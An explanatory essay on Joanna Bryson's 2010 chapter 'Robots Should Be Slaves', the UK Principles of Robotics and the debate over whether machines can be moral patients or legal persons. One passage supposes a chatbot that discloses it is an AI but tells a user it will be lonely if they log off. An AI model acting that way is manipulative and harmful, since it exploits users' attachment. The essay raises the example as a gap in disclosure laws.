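# Joanna Bryson's "Robots Should Be Slaves" and her writing on AI ethics, 2010 to 2020

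## What does "Robots Should Be Slaves" argue, and what did Bryson mean by "slaves"?

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) is a short book chapter by Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath. Bryson argues that robots are tools which people own, that nobody should describe them as persons or hold them responsible for what they do, and that builders have a duty not to make any robot to which its owner would owe anything. The chapter is part of a long argument in AI ethics over whether a machine could ever have a moral claim on anyone. Bryson treats that largely as a question about what people choose to build. The publisher, John Benjamins, lists 283 other publications that cite the chapter, some from 2025 and 2026. The title, which Bryson has since come to regret, probably accounts for a good part of that attention.

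### Where the chapter came from

Bryson has a research degree in psychology from Edinburgh and a 2001 doctorate in computer science from MIT, according to her curriculum vitae. John Danaher, who interviewed her for the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), described her main interest as using AI to understand natural intelligence.

Bryson's concern with ethics goes back to Cog, an MIT project to build a humanoid robot, on which she worked in 1993 and 1994. In *A Proposal for the Humanoid Agent-builders League (HAL)*, Bryson (2000) recalled that strangers who heard about the project, many of them doctoral students at Harvard and MIT, would say unprompted that unplugging Cog would be unethical. At the time, Cog was a collection of aluminium and motors that did nothing and was not plugged in. Most visitors who learned this still said that no one should unplug Cog once it worked. The project's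 leaders at first answered that a robot should be treated as deserving moral attention when people began to empathise with it. Bryson thought empathy was a poor guide because people empathise with soap opera characters and pet rocks but fail to empathise with human beings of another religion.

Bryson and Phil Kime, a colleague at Edinburgh, offered an explanation in *Just Another Artifact* (1998). They argued that people feel obliged to whatever they identify with, and that they identify too readily with computers because they see language, mathematics and reason as the marks of a human being. This habit is called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, motives or standing to something that is not human. Bryson and Kime called their paper "primarily speculative", which is fair, but it contains a practical idea that the 2010 chapter relies on. Engineers can copy a program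 and its memories, so they can spare people the choice between saving a unique machine and saving a human being.

The 2000 paper turned these thoughts into a half-joking code of conduct for a professional league modelled on magicians' unions. Members would promise not to persuade customers that an artificial agent's needs mattered as much as those of people or animals. They would give users a way to save any agent that learned over time, and they would never create an agent that suffered or had good reason to fear its own death. Some of these ideas reappeared in the UK's Principles of Robotics.

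The chapter grew out of a forum on artificial companions at the Oxford Internet Institute in October 2007. Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist who led a European project called Companions, organised the forum and later edited a book from it. In *Digital Companions*, written at the time, Dutton (2007) noted how quickly the idea of artificial companions drew engineers into questions of psychology and politics. In the book's opening pages, *Introducing artificial Companions*, Wilks raised the possibility of such machines having legal responsibilities in future, an idea Bryson rejects outright. Masthoff reviewed the book in *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (2011) and found no consensus among the contributors on what a companion should be. The review contrasted Bryson with David Levy, who expected many people to fall in love with their companions and thought this completely normal.

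### The thesis and its terms

Bryson defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action. Under this definition, a digital assistant that listens and talks is as much a robot as a machine on wheels, because the assistant changes what people do and can buy goods or pass on what it has learned.

Bryson's chapter uses "moral agency" for two ideas that usually have separate names. A moral agent is something that society holds responsible for what it does, and a moral patient is something to which others owe moral obligations. An adult human is both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Bryson writes that many researchers want to build AI with moral agency, meaning AI to which "we would owe ethical obligations", but the usual word for that is patiency. A few pages later, when she discusses military robots, the same phrase means answerability for a killing.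 This can confuse readers, because her worry about individuals is mostly about what they think they owe to robots, while her worry about institutions is about what they blame on robots. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, a later paper by Bryson, keeps the two terms separate.

The chapter's question is which metaphor for robots is correct, and Bryson announces that she will use "correct" in two senses. One is accuracy: what are people really producing? The other is appropriateness: what should they try to build, and how should they sell it? Her answer to both is that makers should design and sell robots, and the law should treat them, "as slaves, not companion peers". Four claims support it:

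1. Servants are good and useful to have, so long as nobody is dehumanised.
2. A robot can serve without being a person.
3. People are right to own robots, and it is natural that they should.
4. Letting people believe that their robots are persons would be wrong.

To the fourth she attaches a corollary, that it would also be wrong to build robots to which we owe personhood.

Bryson means that robots should be "servants you own", not "people you own", although the chapter itself defines a slave as a person whom someone owns. She recognises that the word is alarming because the African slave trade tied slavery to racism and cruelty, and that the worst cruelty comes when people with power stop seeing their subordinates as human. But she argues that dehumanisation is a wrong done to humans, and that calling a machine "human" is also harmful because it devalues the title for people. The philosopher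 Daniel Dennett had advised erring on the side of caution with anything that seems to act intentionally, and she replies briefly that such generosity has drawbacks too.

Bryson says that the corollary follows naturally from the fourth claim, but it also needs a premise about ownership. If a company built a robot that was a person, customers who believed it was a person would be right, so the fourth claim would give no grounds for objecting. Bryson regards our ownership of robots as beyond question, since people design, manufacture and operate them, and none would exist without people's deliberate decisions. A company that manufactured a person would therefore be manufacturing somebody's property, which is slavery in the old sense. In a March 2016 addition to a blog post, Bryson set out the steps: nobody should own a moral subject, her term for anything that is a moral agent or patient; we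 will own whatever we manufacture; so nobody should manufacture a moral subject. The ownership premise is a claim about politics and economics, and she presents it as one. A legislature could in principle free such a being, but the chapter doesn't discuss that possibility.

### What treating robots as persons costs

The drawbacks Bryson lists for an individual are the time and money spent on an artificial companion, the activities the owner gives up for it, and the effect on anyone the owner neglects as a result. She starts from what she calls the default liberal-progressive view, that human attention is precious and people should not waste it on something of no consequence. People have limited time for forming relationships, she argues, and a robot is an easy substitute. Owners can erase its memory of foolish things they did in front of it, and they can turn it off when they are bored.

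Her main evidence is Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone* (2000), which documents a steep fall during the twentieth century in what Putnam calls social capital, roughly the ties that hold a community together. Bryson reports that Putnam's own further research did not support his first explanation. She thinks it "seems likely" that people have been directing their drive to socialise towards radio, television and computer games, each a closer imitation of company than the last. This is conjecture, because she cites no study of whether hours of such "faux-social" entertainment replaced hours with friends, and much else changed during the decades in which television spread. She treats robots only as the next step in this series. She also mentions that online social networking had recently brought other people back into electronic entertainment, which suggests that the series need not run in one direction.

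Bryson does not think attachment to a robot is always harmful. Isolated elderly people are healthier with a companion animal, particularly a dog, and a robot might do some of the same good. She also cites preliminary evidence that sexual assault fell as internet access spread, to suggest that absorption in a machine could keep some people from hurting others. In such cases, over-identifying with AI would be a net benefit. She compares the problem to setting the level of welfare benefits, because probably no level of artificial company would help everyone who needs it without tempting some people who don't. Her proposed remedy, accurate public information about what robots are, is modest and fits the evidence she has.

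The institutional harm is that responsibility moves from people to machines. By 2010 American funders were paying for work on battlefield robots capable of moral decisions, and some robotics professors were suggesting that robots might decide more ethically than soldiers in certain situations. Bryson applies the ordinary rule for tools, under which the operator is normally at fault for any damage but can sue the manufacturer if the tool was defective. She argues that adding sensors and logic does not change this. Nobody expects moral agency from a cash machine or a dishwasher, and she sees no technological reason to expect it from a gun that moves by itself. She expects robots blamed for their own actions in wars abroad to appear soon in police forces and post offices at home, much as aircraft spread from the military to civilian business after the First World War.

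Bryson writes that blaming a robot is like blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees, for being "bad apples". Some of the privates may have been culpable, she says, but ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created their surroundings, and this is even clearer for a machine that an army builds and owns. The comparison illustrates well how a convenient culprit shields the people above, but it is weaker as an argument because a private can share blame with a general. A defender of robot responsibility could say that a robot can likewise share blame with its owner.

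Her other example is a railway station without staff. The machines work well on an ordinary day, and may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk at a small rural station could. Then a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or to find a taxi for the passenger with a flight to catch. The acknowledgements thank East Midlands Trains and Long Eaton station for one of the chapter's examples, so the incident seems to have been real. Bryson argues that automation reduces what a company is responsible for, from what a reasonable human could have done to what the machine can do, and that the company decides how capable a machine to pay for. This is a good point about automation, but the company can escape responsibility this way even if no passenger mistakes a ticket machine for a person, so the story only indirectly supports her claim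 about being "too generous with personhood".

### What builders owe

Bryson argues that servants are useful because they free people to do other things. She cites a survey of British villages between 1574 and 1821 in which about 30% of households had servants, at a time when cooking and cleaning for even a moderately sized family could take two people twelve hours a day. But human servants have their own goals and deserve to pursue them, whereas a robot has only the goals its makers give it. Someone might program a robot to pursue a goal it cannot reach, but failure would distress it only if someone programmed it to respond that way. It could instead register a planning problem. Owners can abuse a robot as they can abuse a car, a piano or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. Bryson thinks it would be sensible for a robot to detect such treatment, report it and perhaps keep out of the way,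 none of which requires it to suffer.

So owners owe a robot only the common decency they owe any artefact, though a robot that was also a unique work of art would deserve what other art deserves. Builders are responsible for making sure of this. Suppose that a person and a robot are both in a burning building and a rescuer can reach only one. Bryson wants a world in which nobody would hesitate to save the person. Nobody would hesitate over a cheap appliance, but they might over a companion robot that had spent years learning its owner's habits, because its loss would be real and the owner could not buy a replacement. The builder should therefore back up the robot's memories continuously, over a wireless network, to a store somewhere else, and give it a mass-produced body that is easy to exchange. A fire would then destroy only hardware, and the owner could get another body, restore the memories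 and perhaps retrain the robot a little for a new home.

A backup alone would not be enough if the robot could suffer in a fire, so Bryson also requires that robots not suffer and that their owners know they don't. She thinks this requirement is easy to meet because making a robot suffer seems to her technically unlikely. She offers no test that a builder could use to check whether a robot suffers.

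The remaining duties concern a robot's appearance. Builders should avoid a human form where possible and let owners see the robot's program-level controls as well as its sociable interface, so that owners understand more accurately what the robot is. The early uses Bryson expects, such as physical help for the infirm, minding and tutoring children, and reminders for people with poor memories, do not need a human shape. People may still name their robots and talk to them, as some people talk to plants. Bryson sums up her position as "obligations regarding robots, but not really to them".

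The chapter offers a second metaphor for readers who dislike the idea of having any servant at home. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had proposed in 1998 that a person's mind can extend into the tools that the person thinks with. Bryson suggests that if a robot's only goals come from its user, it can be regarded as an extension of that user, who perceives, remembers and does more through it. This is in slight tension with her remark in the conclusion that an autonomous robot by definition has its own internal motivational structure. She reconciles the two by saying that people choose the motivations, so all of a robot's goals derive from ours. The extended mind arguably suits her purposes better than the slave metaphor, since it leaves no second party to pity or blame.

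### The quarrel over the word

Bryson picked the title to get noticed. She told Eric Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that earlier versions of the argument had gone nowhere, and that with a third chance to publish it she wanted to "really get this message across". Readers noticed, but many thought she meant that robots might well be human and that people should treat them badly anyway. "I regret this now", she said, because nothing can break the idea that slaves are humans whom somebody owns. Even Molinsky, in *The Robot Uprising*, his friendly blurb for a programme on the subject, missed her argument and attributed her view to a belief that robots will never be self-aware. In the chapter, she bases her case on what builders choose to make, and in the interview she allowed that people might be able to build something to which they owed obligations.

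Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, raised an objection on the same podcast that would still apply if Bryson had written "servant" instead of "slave". He said that people who treat a thing like a slave will develop "certain symptoms", whether or not the thing is conscious. He added that defenders of slavery before the American Civil War had also said that the people they held were not human. Molinsky replied that robots really are not human. Hampton was willing to grant this, since his concern was with the owners. He offered no evidence from people who own robots, and Bryson's advice against giving robots human forms might reduce the effect he fears. But his claim is about human psychology, so her definitions cannot settle it.

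David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology and long-standing opponent of Bryson on this subject, criticized the metaphor itself. His 2022 conference paper, *Both/And – Why Robots Should not Be Slaves*, starts from the way morals and law divide everything into persons and things. Sociable machines seem to fit neither class. Gunkel argues that treating them as slaves, who have occupied a place between the two since Roman times, creates more problems than it can solve. Elsewhere he has warned that reviving slave law for robots risks repeating the injustices of colonialism. According to Leonardo's *Review of Robot Rights*, an earlier book by Gunkel connected debates about property and slavery to the design of robots, under the label "Slavery 2.0". The legal part of this critique applies more to writers who want to borrow Roman rules than to Bryson, who classes robots entirely as things. But her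 choice of word invited the critique, because slaves fall between persons and things, and she says robots do not.

Bryson gave up the word gradually. Her slides for the 2013 *Ethics panel* at IJCAI, a major AI conference, still had "Robots are servants we own" alongside the word "Slaves". In a blog post updated in 2016, she explained that she had assumed everyone agreed no human can be a slave, so the word would mark robots as plainly not human. She now saw that one cannot use it "without invoking its human history", and had stopped using the line in talks. The change probably came between 2013 and early 2016. A note from February 2021 adds that the metaphor might by then seem insane, but that "master" and "slave" had been common terms in electrical engineering and computing, where engineers were now reconsidering them.

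Bryson kept the same argument when she changed her vocabulary. The same post discusses the artificial workers of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave robots their name, and the replicants of *Blade Runner*. Bryson considers both to be modified clones, which would inherit the difficulties with subordination that apes have evolved. She argues that owning them would be unethical and would permanently damage them.

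## What did the UK's Principles of Robotics say, and what was Bryson's part in them?

In September 2010 Bryson attended a retreat on robot ethics held by two of the UK's public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC). The group wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The rules share the central idea of her chapter from the same year, that a robot is a tool for which somebody must be responsible. But Bryson was one of fourteen authors, and she knows of none who was entirely happy with the rules.

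### The retreat and its purpose

In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*, the academic lawyer Lilian Edwards, writing as Pangloss (2010), described a two-and-a-half-day meeting with about eighteen other experts from robotics, industry, the arts, media studies, psychology and philosophy. Vivienne Parry chaired the meeting. The principles' other authors include Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex and Geoff Pegman of the company RU Robotics.

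Bryson (2016) writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that they told their guests this would severely threaten the economy. She says they also wanted to draw media attention away from certain people who had been spreading fear of robots. Bryson wrote this more than five years later, but documents from the time support her. Edwards, in a post published the same week, mentions the backlash against modified crops as something to avoid. The group also warned roboticists against ending up like the scientists who worked on those crops, whose statements to the press no longer counted for anything.

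Bryson recalls that the councils did not ask for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so everyone spent much of the last day writing one. She also says the academics, not the funders, raised two of its main points: that robots are not responsible parties in law, and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. The councils' staff knew that this would anger some of the researchers they funded.

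### Five rules in place of Asimov's three

The EPSRC put the principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later reissued them for a journal with only minor corrections. Each rule has a semi-legal wording and a plainer one. In short:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design one mainly as a weapon, except for national security.
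2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should make and run robots in keeping with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, so their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Makers should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

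The Principles of Robotics were meant to replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from a 1942 short story but are taken by many people as a serious proposal. Asimov's laws require a robot to keep humans from harm, to obey them, and to protect itself. Bryson explains how the principles correct each law. A robot is not a responsible party and cannot be guilty of killing, so the first rule gives people the duty not to build robots for that purpose. Obedience also implies a moral agent, so the second rule requires people to make robots conform to the law. Since a robot has no self to protect, the third rule protects people from badly made robots.

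Boden and colleagues also had practical objections to Asimov's laws. For example, a robot cannot know every way in which a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what instructions mean. Edwards added that robots could not understand or reason about commands in ordinary language, and would not in the foreseeable future. Language models have since made that reason obsolete. The case for addressing rules to people still holds, because it depends on who should answer for the damage, which isn't determined by how well a robot understands English.

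To support the rule on legal responsibility, the group proposed a register of who is responsible for each robot. They modelled it on Britain's register for cars rather than on the rules for dogs and cats, whose owners did not have to register. A designer and a user could still share liability for an accident, but the register would help an injured person begin to find out who was responsible. Bryson gives the example of a car that has smashed into a house. Even if the car is empty, its owner can be traced through the number plates, and she argues that the same should be possible for a robot. She thinks the group foresaw a problem that drones later caused, and that some countries have since tackled with compulsory licences.

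Seven "high-level messages" accompany the rules. They encourage responsible research and urge roboticists to take public concerns seriously and to work with experts in law, philosophy, social science and the arts. The authors also commit to contacting journalists who publish false accounts. In one message, they leave open whether some robot software should be kept from the public, since amateur hackers could do more with a robot than with a computer.

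### What Bryson contributed

Edwards's post is the best evidence on who wrote what. It contains three draft laws, "scribbled frantically on the back of an envelope", which closely match the first three published principles. She credits Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, with the idea of writing laws for roboticists instead of robots. She says the group then worked on her draft, "particularly a small sub group" that included Winfield and Bryson, "who added two further rules relating to transparency and attribution".

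The "who" in that sentence could mean Bryson alone, Bryson and Winfield, or the whole subgroup. Edwards's phrase "the two we added", in a reply to a reader below the post, makes joint authorship more likely. Bryson does not claim any single rule as hers. She presents herself as one of the invited experts in the abstract of *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017), the journal version of her essay.

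The rule on deception resembles Bryson's earlier work. In its commentary, the group imagines a manufacturer telling a family that their robot toy has needs, so that the family will spend more money on it. In her 2000 code of conduct, Bryson had already asked builders to give up much the same sales pitch. She probably argued for something like this rule at the retreat, but others there had also worked on home robots, and the similarity does not show whose words the group adopted.

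### Three compromises

Winfield (2011), announcing the principles on his blog, called their wording "a negotiated compromise" and said he had reservations about some details. The most obvious compromise is the exception for national security, which was already in Edwards's draft. Bryson writes that most of those present had pacifist leanings and would have liked a plain ban on robots as weapons. But armies were already using them, she says, and colleagues persuaded the group that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a rule everyone knew to be false. She mentions that by 2014 Britain was the world's sixth largest arms dealer. She concedes that the exception might seem to neutralise the rule, but still thinks it important to keep armed robots out of civil society.

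Edwards's draft also referred to robots designed "to kill", and a reader, Ren Reynolds, pointed out that this would rule out automated abattoirs. The published rule refers instead to killing or harming humans.

The group also removed a right to self-defence. Edwards's draft had allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity". That wording might have covered a robot that gave thieves or vandals an electric shock, and the group decided that no robot should carry arms to protect itself. Boden and colleagues acknowledge that this ban goes further than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed something like an assault without reasonable excuse.

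The rule on deception took the longest to word. The group did not want to ban all illusion, because they thought a robot toy could comfort people who can't keep a pet, and that it is sometimes desirable for a robot to seem intelligent. So they prohibited exploiting vulnerable users, and added that anyone who owns or deals with a robot should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They did not settle how this would work, but suggested visible bar codes or a database in which a parent could look up what a child's robot does. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), Tom Sorell, one of the fourteen, and Heather Draper expressed some scepticism about how the rule applies.

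Some roboticists object that their machines work only if they deceive, for example by making a lonely person feel accompanied. Bryson replies that this should be tested, and that she expects experiments to show otherwise, since people become attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly have no mind. This is a good reply, but it also suggests a limit to the rule. If people become attached to things they know are mindless, telling them that a robot is a machine may not stop them from over-investing in it, which is what Bryson wants the rule to do. Her group later studied the matter in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, where Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson ask what transparency means in practice, given that non-specialists struggle to work out a robot's reasoning just by watching it.

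### Objections at the fifth anniversary

On 4 April 2016 the UK's main society for AI research, the AISB, held a workshop in Sheffield to reassess the principles. Bryson and Winfield were among the organisers. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical Principles of Robotics*, report that participants voted on fourteen proposed amendments, additions or reflections. Six won at least two thirds of the vote and another won 53%. (Prescott and Szollosy give the number adopted as nine, which does not match their own breakdown.) Participants agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". Bryson took a more conservative view in her workshop paper, arguing that policy should be hard to change and that the government and the experts should put at least as much effort into any replacement as into the original. The journal *Connection Science* printed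 the principles unchanged in 2017, together with the commentaries.

Tony Prescott, a Sheffield psychologist who chaired the workshop, most directly attacked the idea that robots are merely tools. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) argues that this idea fairly describes most present robots, but that the principles wrongly treat it as true of all robots, always. He says a companion robot could be both a tool and something with which a person has a meaningful relationship. He distinguishes whether robots are merely tools from whether people see them that way, which gives four combinations. In his view, the principles deal with only the one in which robots are tools and people will see them as tools unless a deceptive design misleads them. He worries most that a robot might have a capacity such as suffering and that people would overlook it because they were sure the robot was a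 tool. Prescott discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots, so he has a commercial interest, but that doesn't affect whether the four cases are possible.

Bryson answers such objections by saying that the principles describe robots that companies make and sell as products, not "all conceivable robots". A robot might be a unique work of art, or somebody might find a way to make one suffer, but she thinks building suffering into a product would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. Her position is coherent and follows from the argument of her chapter, but it is not quite what the group wrote. "Robots are products" is a description, and a reader could not tell from it that the group wanted to forbid some robots that engineers might be able to build. Her answer also does not help with Prescott's hardest case, in which a manufacturer unknowingly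 builds a robot that suffers.

Michael Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, argues that the principles rely on an outdated humanism. He says the people they are supposed to serve either never existed in so simple a form or will soon disappear as technology transforms them. Bryson's point about products answers part of this, because rules for goods on sale now can use consumer law's existing idea of a person, whatever people may become later. Szollosy also says that the group failed to produce a lasting set of principles, which is harsh given that the document had helped to shape a British Standard the year before.

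Paula Boddington's criticism is the most useful to anyone who has to apply the rules. In *EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017), she imagines a robot that helps elderly hospital patients to drink. It never spills or scalds, so it is a safe product. But patients who drink more may wet their beds more often, staff may respond by fitting catheters, and some patients may leave hospital permanently incontinent. Others may fall on the way to the toilet. She also argues that when a robot takes over from a care assistant, the assistant's responsibilities pass to other people or get lost, and that naming one responsible person may be unrealistic.

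Bryson's reply about conceivable robots does not address this, because the drinking aid is the kind of commercial product the rules are for. The Principles of Robotics allowed for shared liability, so the complaint about a single responsible person is a little unfair. But a hospital could not use a register of owners to find out who should have noticed the falls.

Others wanted a clearer document. Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, asked for the principles to separate what the law already requires from what they added on ethical grounds. Aurora Voiculescu, in *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics from the new far side of the law*, found no clear definition of a robot in them. Edwards had conceded in 2010 that the principles added little to existing law. She saw them as a blueprint for designers and, above all, a way to reassure the public.

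### Influence on later rules

The principles have no legal force. Bryson (2016), in a blog post soon after the workshop, concluded that they are policy only insofar as governments, reviewers and companies treat them as guidelines. By that measure, their clearest success is British Standard BS 8611, an April 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots. It lists deception, whether intended or not, and anthropomorphism as ethical hazards and, according to Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, gives guidance on reducing such risks.

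Bryson wrote that the principles had heavily influenced the standard. She attended two or three meetings as an observer, left Britain before the committee finished, and gave much of the credit to Winfield, who sat on the working group. The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, a case study on the impact of Winfield's research, states that the principles prompted the formation of the working group. Universities write such case studies to impress assessors, and all the accounts of this influence come from the principles' authors or an author's employer. But the connection is easy to believe because Winfield helped write the principles and also sat on the working group. The case study also reports that UNI Global Union, a federation of more than 650 trade unions, cited the principles as an inspiration for its own list on ethical AI.

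Boden and colleagues mention that *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites the principles. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published this prominent agenda for AI safety research in *AI Magazine* in 2015. The citation shows only that they knew of the principles.

In a March 2023 note added to her 2016 essay, Bryson made the much larger claim that the OECD's five principles for AI were the "same five principles (in a slightly different order)" as the British ones, with some improvements and with a principle on human wellbeing in place of the one on weapons. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted its principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. The British and OECD lists compare as follows.

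| OECD principle (2019) | Nearest UK principle | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing | No robots designed as weapons, except for national security | Different subjects |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Compliance with law and rights, including privacy | Close, but the OECD adds fairness and democratic values |
| Transparency and explainability | No exploitative deception; transparent machine nature | Both want people to know they are dealing with a machine; the OECD also wants them to be able to understand and challenge its results |
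| Robustness, security and safety | Safe and secure products | Very close |
| Accountability | An identifiable person with legal responsibility | Close, though the OECD does not ask for one named person |

Four of the five pairs match reasonably well, so "the same five" is a mild exaggeration. Bryson justifies the remaining pair by saying that the British principles were always meant to serve human wellbeing, which would be true of almost any code of ethics. In her note, she also credits the British group with ruling out lethal robots in policing. The published rule does not mention the police, although the commentary treats killing people outside warfare as clearly wrong.

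None of this shows that the OECD took anything from the British list. Most committees asked for principles on a new technology would list safety, accountability and respect for rights, and many had done so by 2019. A citation or a drafting record could establish influence, but Bryson offers neither.

### The rule on deception and today's chatbots

Legislators have since turned part of the rule on deception into law. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Since 5 November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users they are dealing with a machine at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since 1 January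 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. Operators must also remind users they know to be children at least every three hours.

These laws cover what a machine is. The Principles of Robotics also express the hope that users could find out what a robot "was really manufactured to do". A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and then tell a user that it will be lonely if they log off. Article 5 of the AI Act more closely addresses the worry about exploitation. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If a family spent a little too much on a robot toy's invented needs, that probably wouldn't count as significant harm.

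## Is Bryson right that no machine should be a person, in morals or in law?

Bryson is mostly right about the law. Her moral argument is good guidance for anyone deciding what to build, but it cannot show that no machine will ever deserve moral concern, and she does not claim that it can. The two questions need separate answers because something can often have legal standing without moral standing, or the reverse. For example, a company is a legal person even though it has no feelings, and people can wrong a dog even though it is not a legal person.

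### The argument about what to build

Bryson gave her fullest moral argument in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, which began as a 2012 symposium paper and became a journal article in 2018. Combined with the ownership argument already described, it runs as follows:

1. People will own whatever they manufacture.
2. Nobody should own a moral patient.
3. Designers choose what a machine is like, including whether it has the traits of a moral patient.
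4. So designers should not make machines that are moral patients.

Bryson accepts that engineers may be able to make a machine that meets today's standards for moral agency or patiency, and that a society could decide to treat it accordingly, but she denies that anyone has to. She concludes with a rule for builders. In her 2013 slides, *We're Already Succeeding & It's Already Scary / Wonderful*, she wrote that people who make robots are "ethically obliged to ensure we have no ethical obligations to AI".

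She handles moral agency separately. By her definition, a machine can take a moral action if it has several options, society considers one of them better, and the machine can recognise that option and act on it. Dogs and small children can do this too. But a society decides whom to hold responsible, and she sees no good reason to choose the machine. If a machine does what its makers intended, they are responsible for it as they would be for any tool. If they made it so opaque that they can only control it by punishing it, they were negligent. Bryson finds one opposing argument persuasive: treating a very complex machine as responsible might someday be the simplest way to control it. She replies that nobody has yet shown this to be necessary.

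Part of Bryson's case concerns the machine's own welfare. She thinks it would be wrong to build a machine that competes with people for resources, longs for higher status or fears its own extinction. Social animals have such drives because they evolved, and a designer can leave them out of a machine.

### Would making a person mean owning one?

The philosopher Stephen Petersen agrees with Bryson that nobody may own a person, but he thinks people could make artificial persons without owning them. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) imagined a robot as intelligent as a human that enjoys clean laundry as much as people enjoy sex, and so wants to do the washing. He argues that letting it do so would not be slavery, because slaves work against their will. He compares the robot to retrievers, which people bred to love fetching and which would be worse off without it.

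Most critics answer that engineering humans to love drudgery would be repulsive, so engineering robots to love it must be wrong too. Petersen looked for a moral theory that would condemn both and did not find one. An Aristotelian can say that humans have a natural way to flourish, but robots have no nature apart from their design. A utilitarian can say that a life of laundry is poorer than one of friendship and philosophy, but the laundry robot has not lost a better life, because it would not have existed without that design. Whether adding a contented but limited life makes the world worse is an unsolved problem in population ethics.

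In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen also answered the worry that a person with built-in desires would not be free. If evolution eventually produced humans who loved helping others above all else, they would presumably be as free as anyone now alive. A machine that assembled an exact copy of such a human would therefore have made a free person, even though somebody had chosen that person's desires.

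Bryson agrees with some of this. She thinks designers could remove the misery of being subordinate, and she traces much of the opposing view to an assumption that all minds care about dominance as apes do. She and Petersen disagree mainly about what happens after the sale. Petersen says that a robot which lost interest in laundry would be free to leave, and that forcing it to stay would be slavery. A customer could commission such a robot but would not own it, just as paying an obstetrician does not make parents the owners of their baby. Petersen calls this a hunch. Few companies would sell an expensive product that could resign, and few customers would buy one. So Bryson's first premise holds up well as a prediction about markets.

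Petersen also warned that people would have strong economic reasons to convince themselves that robot servitude is acceptable, and he recommended a wide margin for error. In practice, his position is fairly close to Bryson's. According to the blog post *Does conscious AI deserve rights?* (2020), Bryson asked, "why should we build AI that needs us to be fair to it?", given how hard people already find it to be fair.

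### Caution, and whether traits matter at all

According to Bryson, Daniel Dennett calls for caution because of the harm of trivialising a sentient being. She bases her reply on the harms to individuals and institutions described earlier. Neither estimates how likely or how large these harms are, so comparing them remains a matter of judgement.

The implications of Dennett's advice depend on whether the machine already exists. Before anyone has built a machine whose moral status is in doubt, caution supports Bryson's position, since leaving it unbuilt avoids both mistakes. Once it exists, people have to decide how to treat it, and caution supports giving it some protection. That protection could be much weaker than personhood. For example, a ban on gratuitous cruelty would restrict people very little and would not shift any responsibility from them to the machine.

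David Gunkel disagrees with Bryson about how to decide moral standing, as well as about the slave metaphor. He doubts that people should begin by looking for a qualifying property such as consciousness, which nobody can observe directly in another being. He thinks moral standing arises in how people respond to others they encounter. His *Robot Rights* (2018) distinguishes whether robots can have rights from whether they should, and places Bryson among those who answer yes to the first question and no to the second. In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel argued that writers on healthcare robots had mostly discussed how to control a robot's decisions to protect patients' rights, and had neglected how people ought to respond to a machine that cares for them.

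Bryson agrees with Gunkel that no fact about a machine settles its place in society, and she notes that societies already protect flags and holy books. But she has distrusted people's responses to machines as a guide since she worked on Cog, and she adds that companies can exploit those responses to sell products. This is a strong objection to Gunkel, who needs a way to distinguish a moral encounter from effective marketing.

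However, Bryson's theory fits awkwardly with her rule for builders. If moral patients are whatever a society agrees to look after, a society could refuse to look after any machine, and designers could then build what they liked. Her rule makes sense only if some traits matter before anyone recognises them. The obvious candidate is sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience, which many philosophers think is enough to give a being moral status. Bryson seems to rely on something like this when she says that making artefacts suffer would be wrong.

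### Do designers really choose?

The third premise is the weakest. Developers choose a language model's architecture, its training data and the behaviour they reward, but the model acquires most of its abilities in training without anyone specifying them. If a capacity to suffer could arise the same way, Prescott's case of a manufacturer that unknowingly builds a suffering robot becomes a practical worry.

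In *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, Bryson (2019) argued that a designer who builds chance into a system has still made a deliberate choice. By contrast, she wrote, parents cannot choose whether their child will have the social drives humans share with other primates. She has also said that using machine learning excuses nobody, since engineers understand the principles of optimisation and can test what a system does. These are good arguments about who should answer for a machine, but they do not show that its designers got the traits they wanted, and engineers have no accepted test for suffering.

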